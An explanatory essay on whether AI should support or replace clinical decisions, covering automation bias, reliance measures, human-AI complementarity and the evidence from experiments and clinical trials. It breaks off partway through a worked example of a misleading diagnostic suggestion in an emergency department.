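# Should AI support or replace clinical decision-making, and how can it avoid pushing clinicians into errors?

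## Clinical decision support and the ways clinicians rely on it

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, warnings or predictions while they are making a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis, a drug, a dose or the next test. Such systems date from the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the traditional design, in which the software matches a patient's characteristics against a computerised store of medical knowledge and presents an assessment or recommendation, and the clinician decides what to do with it. Many newer systems use what is now called artificial intelligence (AI), deriving their output from patterns in large bodies of data rather than from rules written by doctors.

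On some tests of diagnostic skill, an AI system working alone now does better than clinicians who use it. This has started a dispute over whether such systems should keep advising clinicians or take over some of their decisions. Advice can also cause errors, because every system is sometimes wrong, and a clinician who would have decided correctly alone may change their mind after seeing a wrong recommendation.

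### What the clinician sees

The simplest kind of decision support is the rule-based alert. Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A rule in the prescribing software pairs these two drugs, and a warning appears that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* calls alerts active if the user must act on them before continuing, and passive if they merely appear. In both cases, the doctor can read the rule and judge whether it matters for this patient.

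An image classifier, by contrast, has no rule that a clinician can read. Its developers train it on many thousands of images that experts have labelled, until it can assign a new image to a category. A radiologist who opens the chest X-ray of a breathless patient might see a score of 0.87 for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and a coloured patch over the region that contributed most to the score. If the score falls below the threshold for a warning, the radiologist sees nothing and can easily take that for reassurance.

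A language model is a program that learns to generate text by training on very large amounts of it. The clinician types in a description of the case, such as a 58-year-old man with three weeks of fever and a new heart murmur. The model returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses in fluent prose, with reasons for each and suggestions for further tests. The clinician can then ask follow-up questions or object. The answer may change with the wording of the question, so two doctors who describe the same patient differently may get different advice.

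### Four roles in a decision

Clinicians can see the same software's advice at different points in a decision. For example, a clinic might use a program that scores screening mammograms for signs of cancer. It could show the radiologist the score and the suspicious region as soon as the image opens, so that the radiologist forms a judgement with the advice in view. Or it could hide the score until the radiologist has recorded a finding, then show it as a second opinion that the radiologist may accept or reject.

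The program can also sort cases. It scores all of the day's mammograms and either moves the most suspicious to the top of the list or sends the low-scoring ones to one reader and the rest to two. Radiologists still read every image, but the program's score determines how soon and how carefully they read it. In the remaining role, the autonomous decision, the program reports that a mammogram is clear, and the patient gets the letter without any clinician having looked at the image.

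These boundaries can blur. A sorting program becomes an autonomous one once the clinic stops reading the lowest-scoring cases. The effect of advice is easier to measure with a second opinion than with the other arrangements, because there is a record of what the clinician thought before receiving the advice.

### Where the principle of support comes from

Most of medicine has officially settled on software that supports clinicians rather than replacing them. The disappointments of one early project, INTERNIST-1, did much to establish this principle. A group at the University of Pittsburgh began developing the program in the 1970s to take in a complete internal medicine case and work towards one or more diagnoses. It performed impressively on difficult published cases but was close to unusable in practice. Miller (2010) estimates in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference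 (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a typical analysis took 60 to 90 minutes of the clinician's time, much of it spent translating the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary.

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Miller and Masarie, two members of the project, blamed the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs on the ambition of the early designs. Under the "Greek Oracle" model, a physician brought a case to the program, answered its questions and otherwise deferred to it. Summarising the objection in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, Shortliffe wrote that the model wasted physicians' special skills of observation and gave them too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case.

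Their own replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), answered narrower questions in seconds or a few minutes. A clinician could enter fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and QMR would list 135 ranked possibilities, with subacute bacterial endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining) at the top. Or the clinician could propose a diagnosis and have QMR list the findings the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and those nobody had yet checked. According to Miller, its developers assumed that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when they meet a difficult case.

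The complaint about the hour at the terminal no longer has much force, because a language model accepts ordinary prose and replies within seconds. Miller's broader argument is harder to dismiss. He points out that diagnosis unfolds over time, as the clinician takes the patient's history, does an examination, orders tests and sometimes tries a treatment to see whether it works. It is seldom a single act of matching findings to a disease, so he held that computer diagnosis should supplement the clinician's own diagnostic skill.

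The best-known version of the principle comes from Friedman (2009), who proposed in *A “Fundamental Theorem” of Biomedical Informatics* that a person working in partnership with an information resource is "better" than the same person unassisted. It is a theorem only in a loose sense, since Friedman offered it as a statement of what the field is for. He did not say how either would compare with the resource working alone. That omission hardly mattered when the software was INTERNIST-1. Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) try to fill the gap in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, proposing that a "learning biomedical ecosystem" which continuously optimises the collaboration will outperform humans or AI alone. This is a much stronger claim, and their article is a viewpoint that analyses no data.

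The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of US physicians, uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence". According to the AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, the term emphasises that AI is designed to enhance human intelligence rather than replace it.

US law makes a similar assumption. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices, reissued its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), twice in January 2026. To qualify, software must let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they need not rely primarily on it, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*. An interaction alert with a readable rule can therefore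 qualify. Software that analyses medical images, such as the X-ray classifier, does not qualify, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Nor does software for time-critical decisions, as JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains.

### How many physicians use AI

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, provides the most recent broad figures for the United States. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, announced that 81 per cent use AI in their practices, compared with 38 per cent in 2023. The survey supports a somewhat lower figure, because the 81 per cent includes 9 per cent who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. The share who named at least one use they had incorporated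 into their practice was 72 per cent, up from 48 per cent in 2024.

Only 17 per cent of the physicians reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12 per cent in 2024. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39 per cent, up from 13 per cent in 2024. The two uses probably overlap, since a doctor who asks for the standard of care for a particular patient's condition is already seeking help with a decision. The figures are self-reported, and the AMA warns against strict comparison between years because it lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 for 2026 and counted partly completed questionnaires for the first time.

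### Over-reliance, under-reliance and related terms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. A clinician makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice from the machine, such as stopping a drug the patient needs because of a mistaken alert. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a small pneumothorax on an X-ray that the classifier left unmarked. Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no bad recommendation on record.

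Automation bias is a tendency, while over-reliance and under-reliance are behaviours in particular cases. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. One possible cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm even when the algorithm is known to be more accurate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) links such avoidance to, among other things, people's confidence that they can decide without advice. But doctors can under-rely without any aversion to algorithms. After forty irrelevant drug alerts in a morning, many would dismiss a correct one without reading it.

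Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. A clinician may distrust a program but follow it because nothing better is available, or trust it in general but overrule it for a particular patient. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot establish whether clinicians follow the right advice.

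### Measuring whether clinicians follow the right advice

The obvious measure of reliance, how often the clinician's final answer agrees with the AI's, doesn't show whether the advice influenced the decision. A doctor who agrees with correct advice may have learned something from it or may have already known the answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for one decision before the advice and another after it. Sorting cases by whether the clinician's first decision was right and whether the AI was right gives four groups.

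| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician first right | Advice confirms a right answer | Keeping the answer is correct; switching is a harmful reversal |
| Clinician first wrong | Switching repairs the error; keeping the answer is under-reliance | Advice offers no correction |

"Harmful reversal" here means a change from a right decision to a wrong one after wrong advice. The two measures that Schemmer and colleagues propose both come from the cells in which clinician and AI disagree. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) those where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong:

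RAIR = cases in which the clinician adopted the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases in which the clinician kept the right answer ⁠÷ all cases in which the clinician was first right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a clinician who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases of agreement because, when the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on themselves. Their definition of over-reliance is therefore narrower than the usual one. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists the competing labels side by side, and the traditional scheme also counts people as over-reliant when they start with a wrong answer, receive the same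 wrong advice and keep their answer.

RAIR and RSR can be calculated only if the clinician records a decision before seeing the AI's advice. They also suit yes-or-no questions best. With twenty candidate diagnoses, the clinician and the AI can both give different wrong diagnoses, and a switch from one wrong diagnosis to another affects neither measure.

In their own online experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 members of the public to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Among participants who received advice without explanations, RSR was about 72 per cent and RAIR about 30 per cent. Accuracy changed little, from 55.5 per cent before the advice to 53.9 per cent after it, because participants changed their minds in both directions and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Percentages from a hotel-review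 task are weak evidence about medicine, but gains and losses from AI advice can cancel out there in the same way.

Consider 100 invented patients with chest pain, and a single question about each: is there a blood clot in the lung? The physicians, deciding alone, are right about 70 patients. The software is right about 80. Both are right about 60 patients, only the physicians about 10, only the software about 20, and neither about the last 10. Assume that nobody changes an answer with which the software agrees. The number of right final answers is then

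70 + (20 × RAIR) − (10 × (1 − RSR)).

Now let the hospital try a plain display of the advice, and later a more persuasive one.

| | RAIR | RSR | Errors repaired | Harmful reversals | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Plain display | 0.50 | 0.80 | 10 | 2 | 78 |
| Persuasive display | 0.75 | 0.40 | 15 | 6 | 79 |
| Physicians always follow | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20 | 10 | 80 |

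Accuracy rises at every step down the table, but so does the number of patients harmed by the advice. A hospital that tracked only the last column would conclude that the persuasive display was the better product and miss that harmful reversals had tripled. One of the six patients harmed might be a woman with a clot whose physician was about to order a scan, saw a low probability on the screen and sent her home. The average gives her the same weight as a patient who was spared an unnecessary scan.

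The patients helped by the advice matter as much as those harmed by it, so preferring the display that produces 79 right answers to the one that produces 78 would be reasonable if all errors were equally serious and no other display were available. But errors in medicine are rarely equally serious, and Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between a person who gave up a correct decision because of wrong advice and a person who could not have solved the case anyway. Other displays are also possible. Physicians who accepted all of the software's useful corrections and none of its mistakes would be right about 90 patients, compared with 80 for the software alone. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach 90, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to recognise. Still, more persuasion would close very little of the large gap between 79 and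 90, since physicians who followed every recommendation would be right about only 80 patients.

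## When a clinician and an AI together do better than either alone

A clinician and an AI achieve complementarity when they do better together than the better of the two does alone. In the chest-pain example, the software alone was right about 80 patients, so any score above 80 would have qualified. Physicians would have been right about 90 if they had accepted every useful correction from the software and none of its mistakes, but complementarity doesn't require that. Whether a team achieves it depends partly on how well the clinician tells good advice from bad, and partly on how often each is right when the other is wrong.

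### The condition for complementarity

Let *a* be the share of cases that clinician and AI both get right, *b* the share that only the clinician gets right, and *c* the share that only the AI gets right. Alone, the clinician scores *a* + *b* and the AI scores *a* + *c*. Assume again that the clinician never changes an answer with which the AI agrees. The team then keeps all of *a*, picks up the part of *c* where the clinician adopts the AI's right answer, and holds on to the part of *b* where the clinician resists wrong advice:

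team accuracy = a + (c × RAIR) + (b × RSR)

Subtracting the clinician's own score, *a* + *b*, shows that the team beats the clinician when

c × RAIR > b × (1 − RSR).

In words, the advice must repair more errors than it causes. Subtracting the AI's score instead shows that the team beats the AI when

b × RSR > c × (1 − RAIR).

For a clinician and an AI together to do better than the AI alone, the clinician must catch more of the AI's errors than he or she rejects of its correct recommendations. Complementarity requires the team to do better than both the AI alone and the clinician alone, which means doing better than whichever of the two is stronger.

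Consider two invented clinics with 100 cases each.

| | Clinic with the stronger AI | Clinic with the stronger clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (a) | 65 | 65 |
| Only the clinicians right (b) | 5 | 15 |
| Only the AI right (c) | 20 | 10 |
| RAIR | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| RSR | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Clinicians alone | 70 | 80 |
| AI alone | 85 | 75 |
| Together | 80.5 | 83 |

Where the AI is stronger, the clinicians adopt 12 of its 20 useful corrections and keep 3.5 of the 5 answers that only they had right, so the team gets 65 + 12 + 3.5 = 80.5 cases right. This is much better than the clinicians would have done alone, but 4.5 cases worse than the AI, because they turn down 8 correct recommendations and catch only 3.5 AI errors. In the clinic with the stronger clinicians, they adopt 6 useful corrections, turn down 4 and catch 12 AI errors. That team gets 65 + 6 + 12 = 83 cases right, more than either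 the clinicians or the AI would alone.

The clinicians who achieve complementarity are slightly better at resisting wrong advice, but that difference doesn't explain their success. If the other clinic's RSR also rose to 0.8, its team would score 81, still below the AI's 85. Even clinicians who always resisted wrong advice would have to adopt more than three quarters of the AI's useful corrections to beat the AI, because they know better than it does in only 5 cases.

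Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove an easier-to-apply version of this condition. If the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, and the team keeps any answer on which the two agree, the team does better than either alone exactly when clinicians who overrule the AI are right more often than not. In the clinic with the stronger AI, clinicians overrule it 11.5 times and are right 3.5 times, or 30 per cent. In the other clinic, they are right 12 times out of 16, or 75 per cent.

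Whichever party is stronger, the team can outperform both only if, when they disagree, clinicians switch to the AI's answer at a higher rate when the AI is right (RAIR) than when it is wrong (1 − RSR). If the two rates were equal, the team's score would lie between the clinicians' score and the AI's. The participants who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues barely met this requirement. They switched in about 30 per cent of the cases where switching would help and in about 28 per cent of those where it would hurt.

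The assumption that clinicians keep an answer when the AI agrees with it is usually close to the truth. In one exception, among seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues re-analysed, orthopaedists looked for fractures on spinal X-rays with an AI's help. The orthopaedists and the AI were both right at first in 177 readings, but in 16 of these the orthopaedists' final answer was wrong. In 14 readings both were wrong at first, and in 10 of these the final answer was right. The net loss of 6 correct answers mattered little, because the orthopaedists caught 45 AI errors and rejected only 9 correct recommendations.

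Complementarity has gaps as a standard for judging a clinic. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that it is purely relative, so a poor clinician and a poor AI can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort it took. Nobody can calculate it until the true diagnoses are known, so it can't help a physician decide whether to follow a recommendation about a current patient.

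### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large test of how often people achieve complementarity with AI, and it covered many kinds of work besides medicine. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It compared different kinds of score using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

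People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger.

One of the experiments tested several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy, 73 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. On photographs of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the arithmetic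 of the two clinics would produce a similar split even if they were not. The stronger the AI is relative to the person, the more correct advice the person can wrongly reject and the fewer AI errors there are to catch.

A hospital can't assume that these averages apply to it, because the participants included online workers and students as well as doctors, and about 98 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that comparing the combination with people alone, rather than with the better of the two, is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Whether full automation should be ruled out in medicine is disputed, and these experiments don't resolve it.

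Most of the AI systems in that analysis were not generative. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update restricted to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the studies in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The estimated shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that there is no good reason to think it has grown.

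The comparison with the AI alone rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The evidence that AI helps people at all is weakened by the fact that smaller experiments reported larger benefits, a pattern that can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

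*AutoAnalysis* also has an unusual source of error, because it used AI agents to search for the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The agents repeat this process as new studies appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, in what they call a sanity check. A second AI from another company agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. It also checked the data extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results suggest that gross mistakes are rare, though two AI systems may misread a paper in the same way.

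In medicine, the closest equivalent is an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies in clinical settings. Fitton (2025) reproduces their abstract in *Nature: Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. They found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the team "rarely achieves full complementarity". Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, as one would expect if juniors make more errors that the AI can correct. Clinicians also gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgement first. Because RAIR and RSR require a recorded first judgement, experiments that measure reliance may be using the arrangement in which clinicians benefit less.

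Readers of individual papers are likely to get a more favorable impression. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for human-AI teams, but that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A study can also find a benefit over clinicians alone without testing whether the AI would have done better by itself.

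Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12, while in the others they did worse by 0.17.

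Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and none of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so this is only a promising hypothesis. It would also be harder to apply in a clinic than in a laboratory. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback impedes learning, and a doctor who sends a patient home may not find out for months, if ever, that the diagnosis was wrong.

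### Trials with physicians

An early trial of a language model drew the most attention to this problem in medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4, then a leading model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 26 were attending physicians and 24 were residents, and that each had an hour for up to six cases. Experts scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had used the model, giving credit for the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

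Physicians' median score was 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on the same cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that discusses the trial, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit of access that runs from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8, so the trial did not rule out a modest benefit. The interval for GPT-4's advantage over physicians with conventional resources was wider, from 2 to 30 points.

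Little of that advantage reached the physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, anchored on their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. The shortfall prompted a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, to test versions of GPT-4 built for collaboration.

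The 2024 result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI assistance can do. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of simulated consultations with AI help and 65 per cent without it. After adjustment, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). These figures show a benefit over physicians working alone, but complementarity would also require physicians with AI help to do better than the AI alone.

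Having stronger clinicians does not guarantee a gain either. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomised trial, physicians interpreted electromyography, a test of the electrical activity of muscles. The AI alone scored 0.70 on a scale of report quality, and the physicians scored 0.94 both with and without its help. They were good enough to ignore the weaker AI, but it had little to add to their work. The averages could also be equal because the AI helped physicians correct a few errors but led them to change a similar number of correct interpretations to wrong ones.

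### Pooling independent answers

A 2025 study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development seems to contradict all this. It found that groups combining human diagnosticians and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one or the other. The institute's summary, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, reports that medical professionals and five language models made more than 40,000 diagnoses across over 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI systems outperformed 85 per cent of the individual humans. Yet adding even one AI to a group of humans, or one human to a group of AIs, substantially improved the result. When the AI systems failed, a human often knew the answer.

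This can be true despite the disappointing experiments because the members of these groups answered separately, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards in a simulation. No physician read the AI's diagnosis and then decided whether to give up his or her own.

A majority vote is much more accurate when the voters' errors are independent than when they all make the same errors. Suppose three diagnosticians answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Their majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same patient. If they always erred on the same patients, the vote would be right only 80 per cent of the time. Showing everyone the AI's answer first pushes the group towards this second case, because everyone who adopts a wrong answer from the AI makes the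 same mistake.

Combining a physician and an AI has a further advantage in open-ended diagnosis, where the institute reports that the benefit was greatest. A patient with fever and joint pain might have any of dozens of diseases. If the physician and the AI make errors independently, they will probably choose different wrong diagnoses, so their agreement on an unusual diagnosis is good evidence that it is correct. It is much weaker evidence if the physician saw the AI's list first.

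Voting doesn't help in the usual case of one physician and one AI, because any disagreement is a tie. If they break ties by always following whoever is more accurate overall, the pair does exactly as well as the better of the two. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem that a rule using only overall accuracy generally cannot produce complementarity. To do better than either alone, the pair needs more opinions or further information, such as how confident each is about the patient in question.

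Berger and colleagues describe complementarity as well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically. The collectives study is therefore strong evidence that humans and AI systems make different errors, so *b* and *c* are both large enough to be useful, but it is weak evidence about what a physician will do with an AI's recommendation. It also used written case descriptions rather than patients and did not examine treatment, and a clinic would have to pay for each additional human opinion.

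### Correct advice left unused

If clinicians and AI systems often err on different patients, a team that does worse than its AI is failing to use some of the AI's correct answers. Campagner and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence of this. In all seven of their clinical studies, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer, so the published counts are enough to calculate RAIR and RSR.

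| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
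| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The teams did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone in the last three tasks, where the clinicians were all at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than both the clinicians and the team. The knee MRI study is the extreme case. In 284 readings, the radiologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the radiologist switched to the right answer in only 46. If they had switched in 93, the team would have narrowly beaten the AI.

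Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can make people so reliant on it that they stop correcting its mistakes. Their own counts fit this explanation badly. In the four tasks where the teams fell short, clinicians faced with wrong advice kept their right answers 85 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the colorectal study, where the team succeeded. All four groups rejected between 59 and 84 per cent of the AI's useful corrections, so they needed to follow its advice more often.

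The counts aren't enough to tell why clinicians didn't listen. Algorithm aversion may be the reason, but people also tend to give too much weight to their own first answer whoever disagrees with it, which Campagner and colleagues call self-anchoring. Telling the two apart would require giving clinicians the same advice under a human's name and an AI's, but these studies tested only AI advice, and five of the seven simulated the AI. RAIR was highest in the two studies that used real systems, which analysed the colorectal videos and the spinal X-rays, but two studies are too few to tell whether that was a coincidence.

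Clinicians can also be willing to accept an AI's advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made a diagnosis from images of the ear and then saw the AI's recommendation. They disagreed with it in 499 of 1,300 assessments and accepted it in 395 of those, and the accepted answer was nearly always correct. Overall, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first diagnosis, so these errors did not come from following wrong advice.

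When these clinicians rejected the AI's advice, they were right in only 33 of 104 cases. Professors of otology rejected it most often, in about a third of disagreements, and were right in 11 of 26 cases. Senior residents were right in 14 of 30, and junior residents in 8 of 48. Experience evidently helped clinicians decide when to overrule the AI, but the professors were no more reliable at this than the senior residents. In the other 71 cases, the AI may also have been wrong, since it and the clinicians were choosing among several ear diseases.

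#### The NOHARM trial

A diagnosis is a single answer that a physician can accept or reject, whereas a treatment plan may have a dozen parts. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) studied what physicians took from an AI when writing such plans. Their 100 cases came from real written consultations in which generalists had asked specialists for advice. In one, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue with it. A good plan would include cancelling the next dose, involving her oncologist, referring her urgently to an allergist and telling her which symptoms should bring her to the emergency department. A plan that stopped the drug but left out the referral would be correct but incomplete.

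The researchers recruited 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 chat and two with any resource they liked. An automated grader compared every plan with actions that specialists had rated for benefit and harm. Plans scored higher if they included a larger share of the appropriate actions and lower if they included inappropriate ones, with the most weight given to errors that could do severe harm.

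Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, but lower than leading language models working alone. The transcripts show that much of this gap arose because GPT-5.4 often recommended appropriate actions in the chat that physicians did not include in their plans. Physicians also thought of appropriate actions that the model had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the model's answers in the chats.

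Many physicians hardly engaged with the model. Those who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and the number of messages did not predict how well they did. Plans by physicians who used AI scored considerably higher than plans by those who didn't, but physicians chose whether to use it, so the ones who did may have differed in skill or had easier cases.

The calculation about adding everything involves no judgement by the physician, only a longer plan. The specialists who rated the actions considered medical harm to the patient but not cost, so a plan with every plausible test could score well and still be a poor use of a clinic's money. The grader was also strict, and often counted an action as missing when the physician had implied it without writing it down. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some physicians may not have thought they needed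 to spell out. But more than 80 per cent of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in the AI systems' own recommendations were omissions, so a physician who copies only part of an AI's list may leave out important actions in addition to those the AI missed.

#### Advice that physicians may not have read

The same loss appears to occur with real patients. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic. Patients answered questions in a structured chat, the AI produced recommendations, and a physician made the final decisions. The sample was 461 visits by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, according to HealthDay's *ACP AI recommendations more often better quality for virtual care visits*. The AI's recommendations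 received higher grades than the physicians' decisions, according to Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025).

Zeltzer and colleagues state that the physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may or may not have viewed them, so the study cannot show that physicians saw better advice and rejected it. ConsultantLive's *Cedars Sinai study finds AI tool could improve care* quotes Caroline Goldzweig, one of the senior researchers, as saying that the major uncertainty was whether physicians had scrolled down to see the suggestions. The researchers also reviewed past visits and had no record of what each physician would have decided without the AI, so nobody can calculate RAIR from the data.

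A physician who prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic against the AI's recommendation might have read the recommendation and disagreed with it, or might never have seen it. The physician might also have learned something from the patient during the visit that the intake chat had not covered, in which case departing from the recommendation could have been reasonable. These possibilities call for different remedies. Moving the recommendation to the top of the screen would help a physician who never scrolled down to it, but not one who had read it and disagreed.

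*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2 per cent of the time and its top suggestion 60.9 per cent of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list, these figures do not show how often it changed a decision. To find out how much good advice goes unused, a clinic would have to record which recommendations physicians opened and, at least in a sample of visits, what they had intended to do before seeing them.

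## Why clinicians follow wrong advice

The radiologists who read knee scans and the physicians in the NOHARM trial lost accuracy mainly because they didn't use good advice. In other experiments, clinicians gave up correct answers, or never reached them, because a computer suggested something else. This tendency is usually called automation bias. A wrong suggestion may change how a clinician sees the case, or lead the clinician to look less carefully. Or the clinician may look carefully, disagree, and then defer because the software is usually right. The remedy depends on the cause, since making radiologists spend longer on every image will not help one who examined the image thoroughly and then deferred.

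### From a wrong suggestion to a wrong decision

Suppose a 67-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden pain in his left side. A decision support program processes the triage nurse's notes and lists a kidney stone first, with a probability of 85 per cent. In fact his aorta, the body's main artery, has swollen and begun to leak, and he may die within hours without surgery.

The physician sees the list before she sees the patient, so she starts with a kidney stone in mind. She asks whether he has had stones before and whether the pain spreads to his groin, and she tests his urine for blood. The test shows a trace, which fits a stone. Because she is looking for signs of one, she doesn't consider that a leaking aorta can produce the same result.

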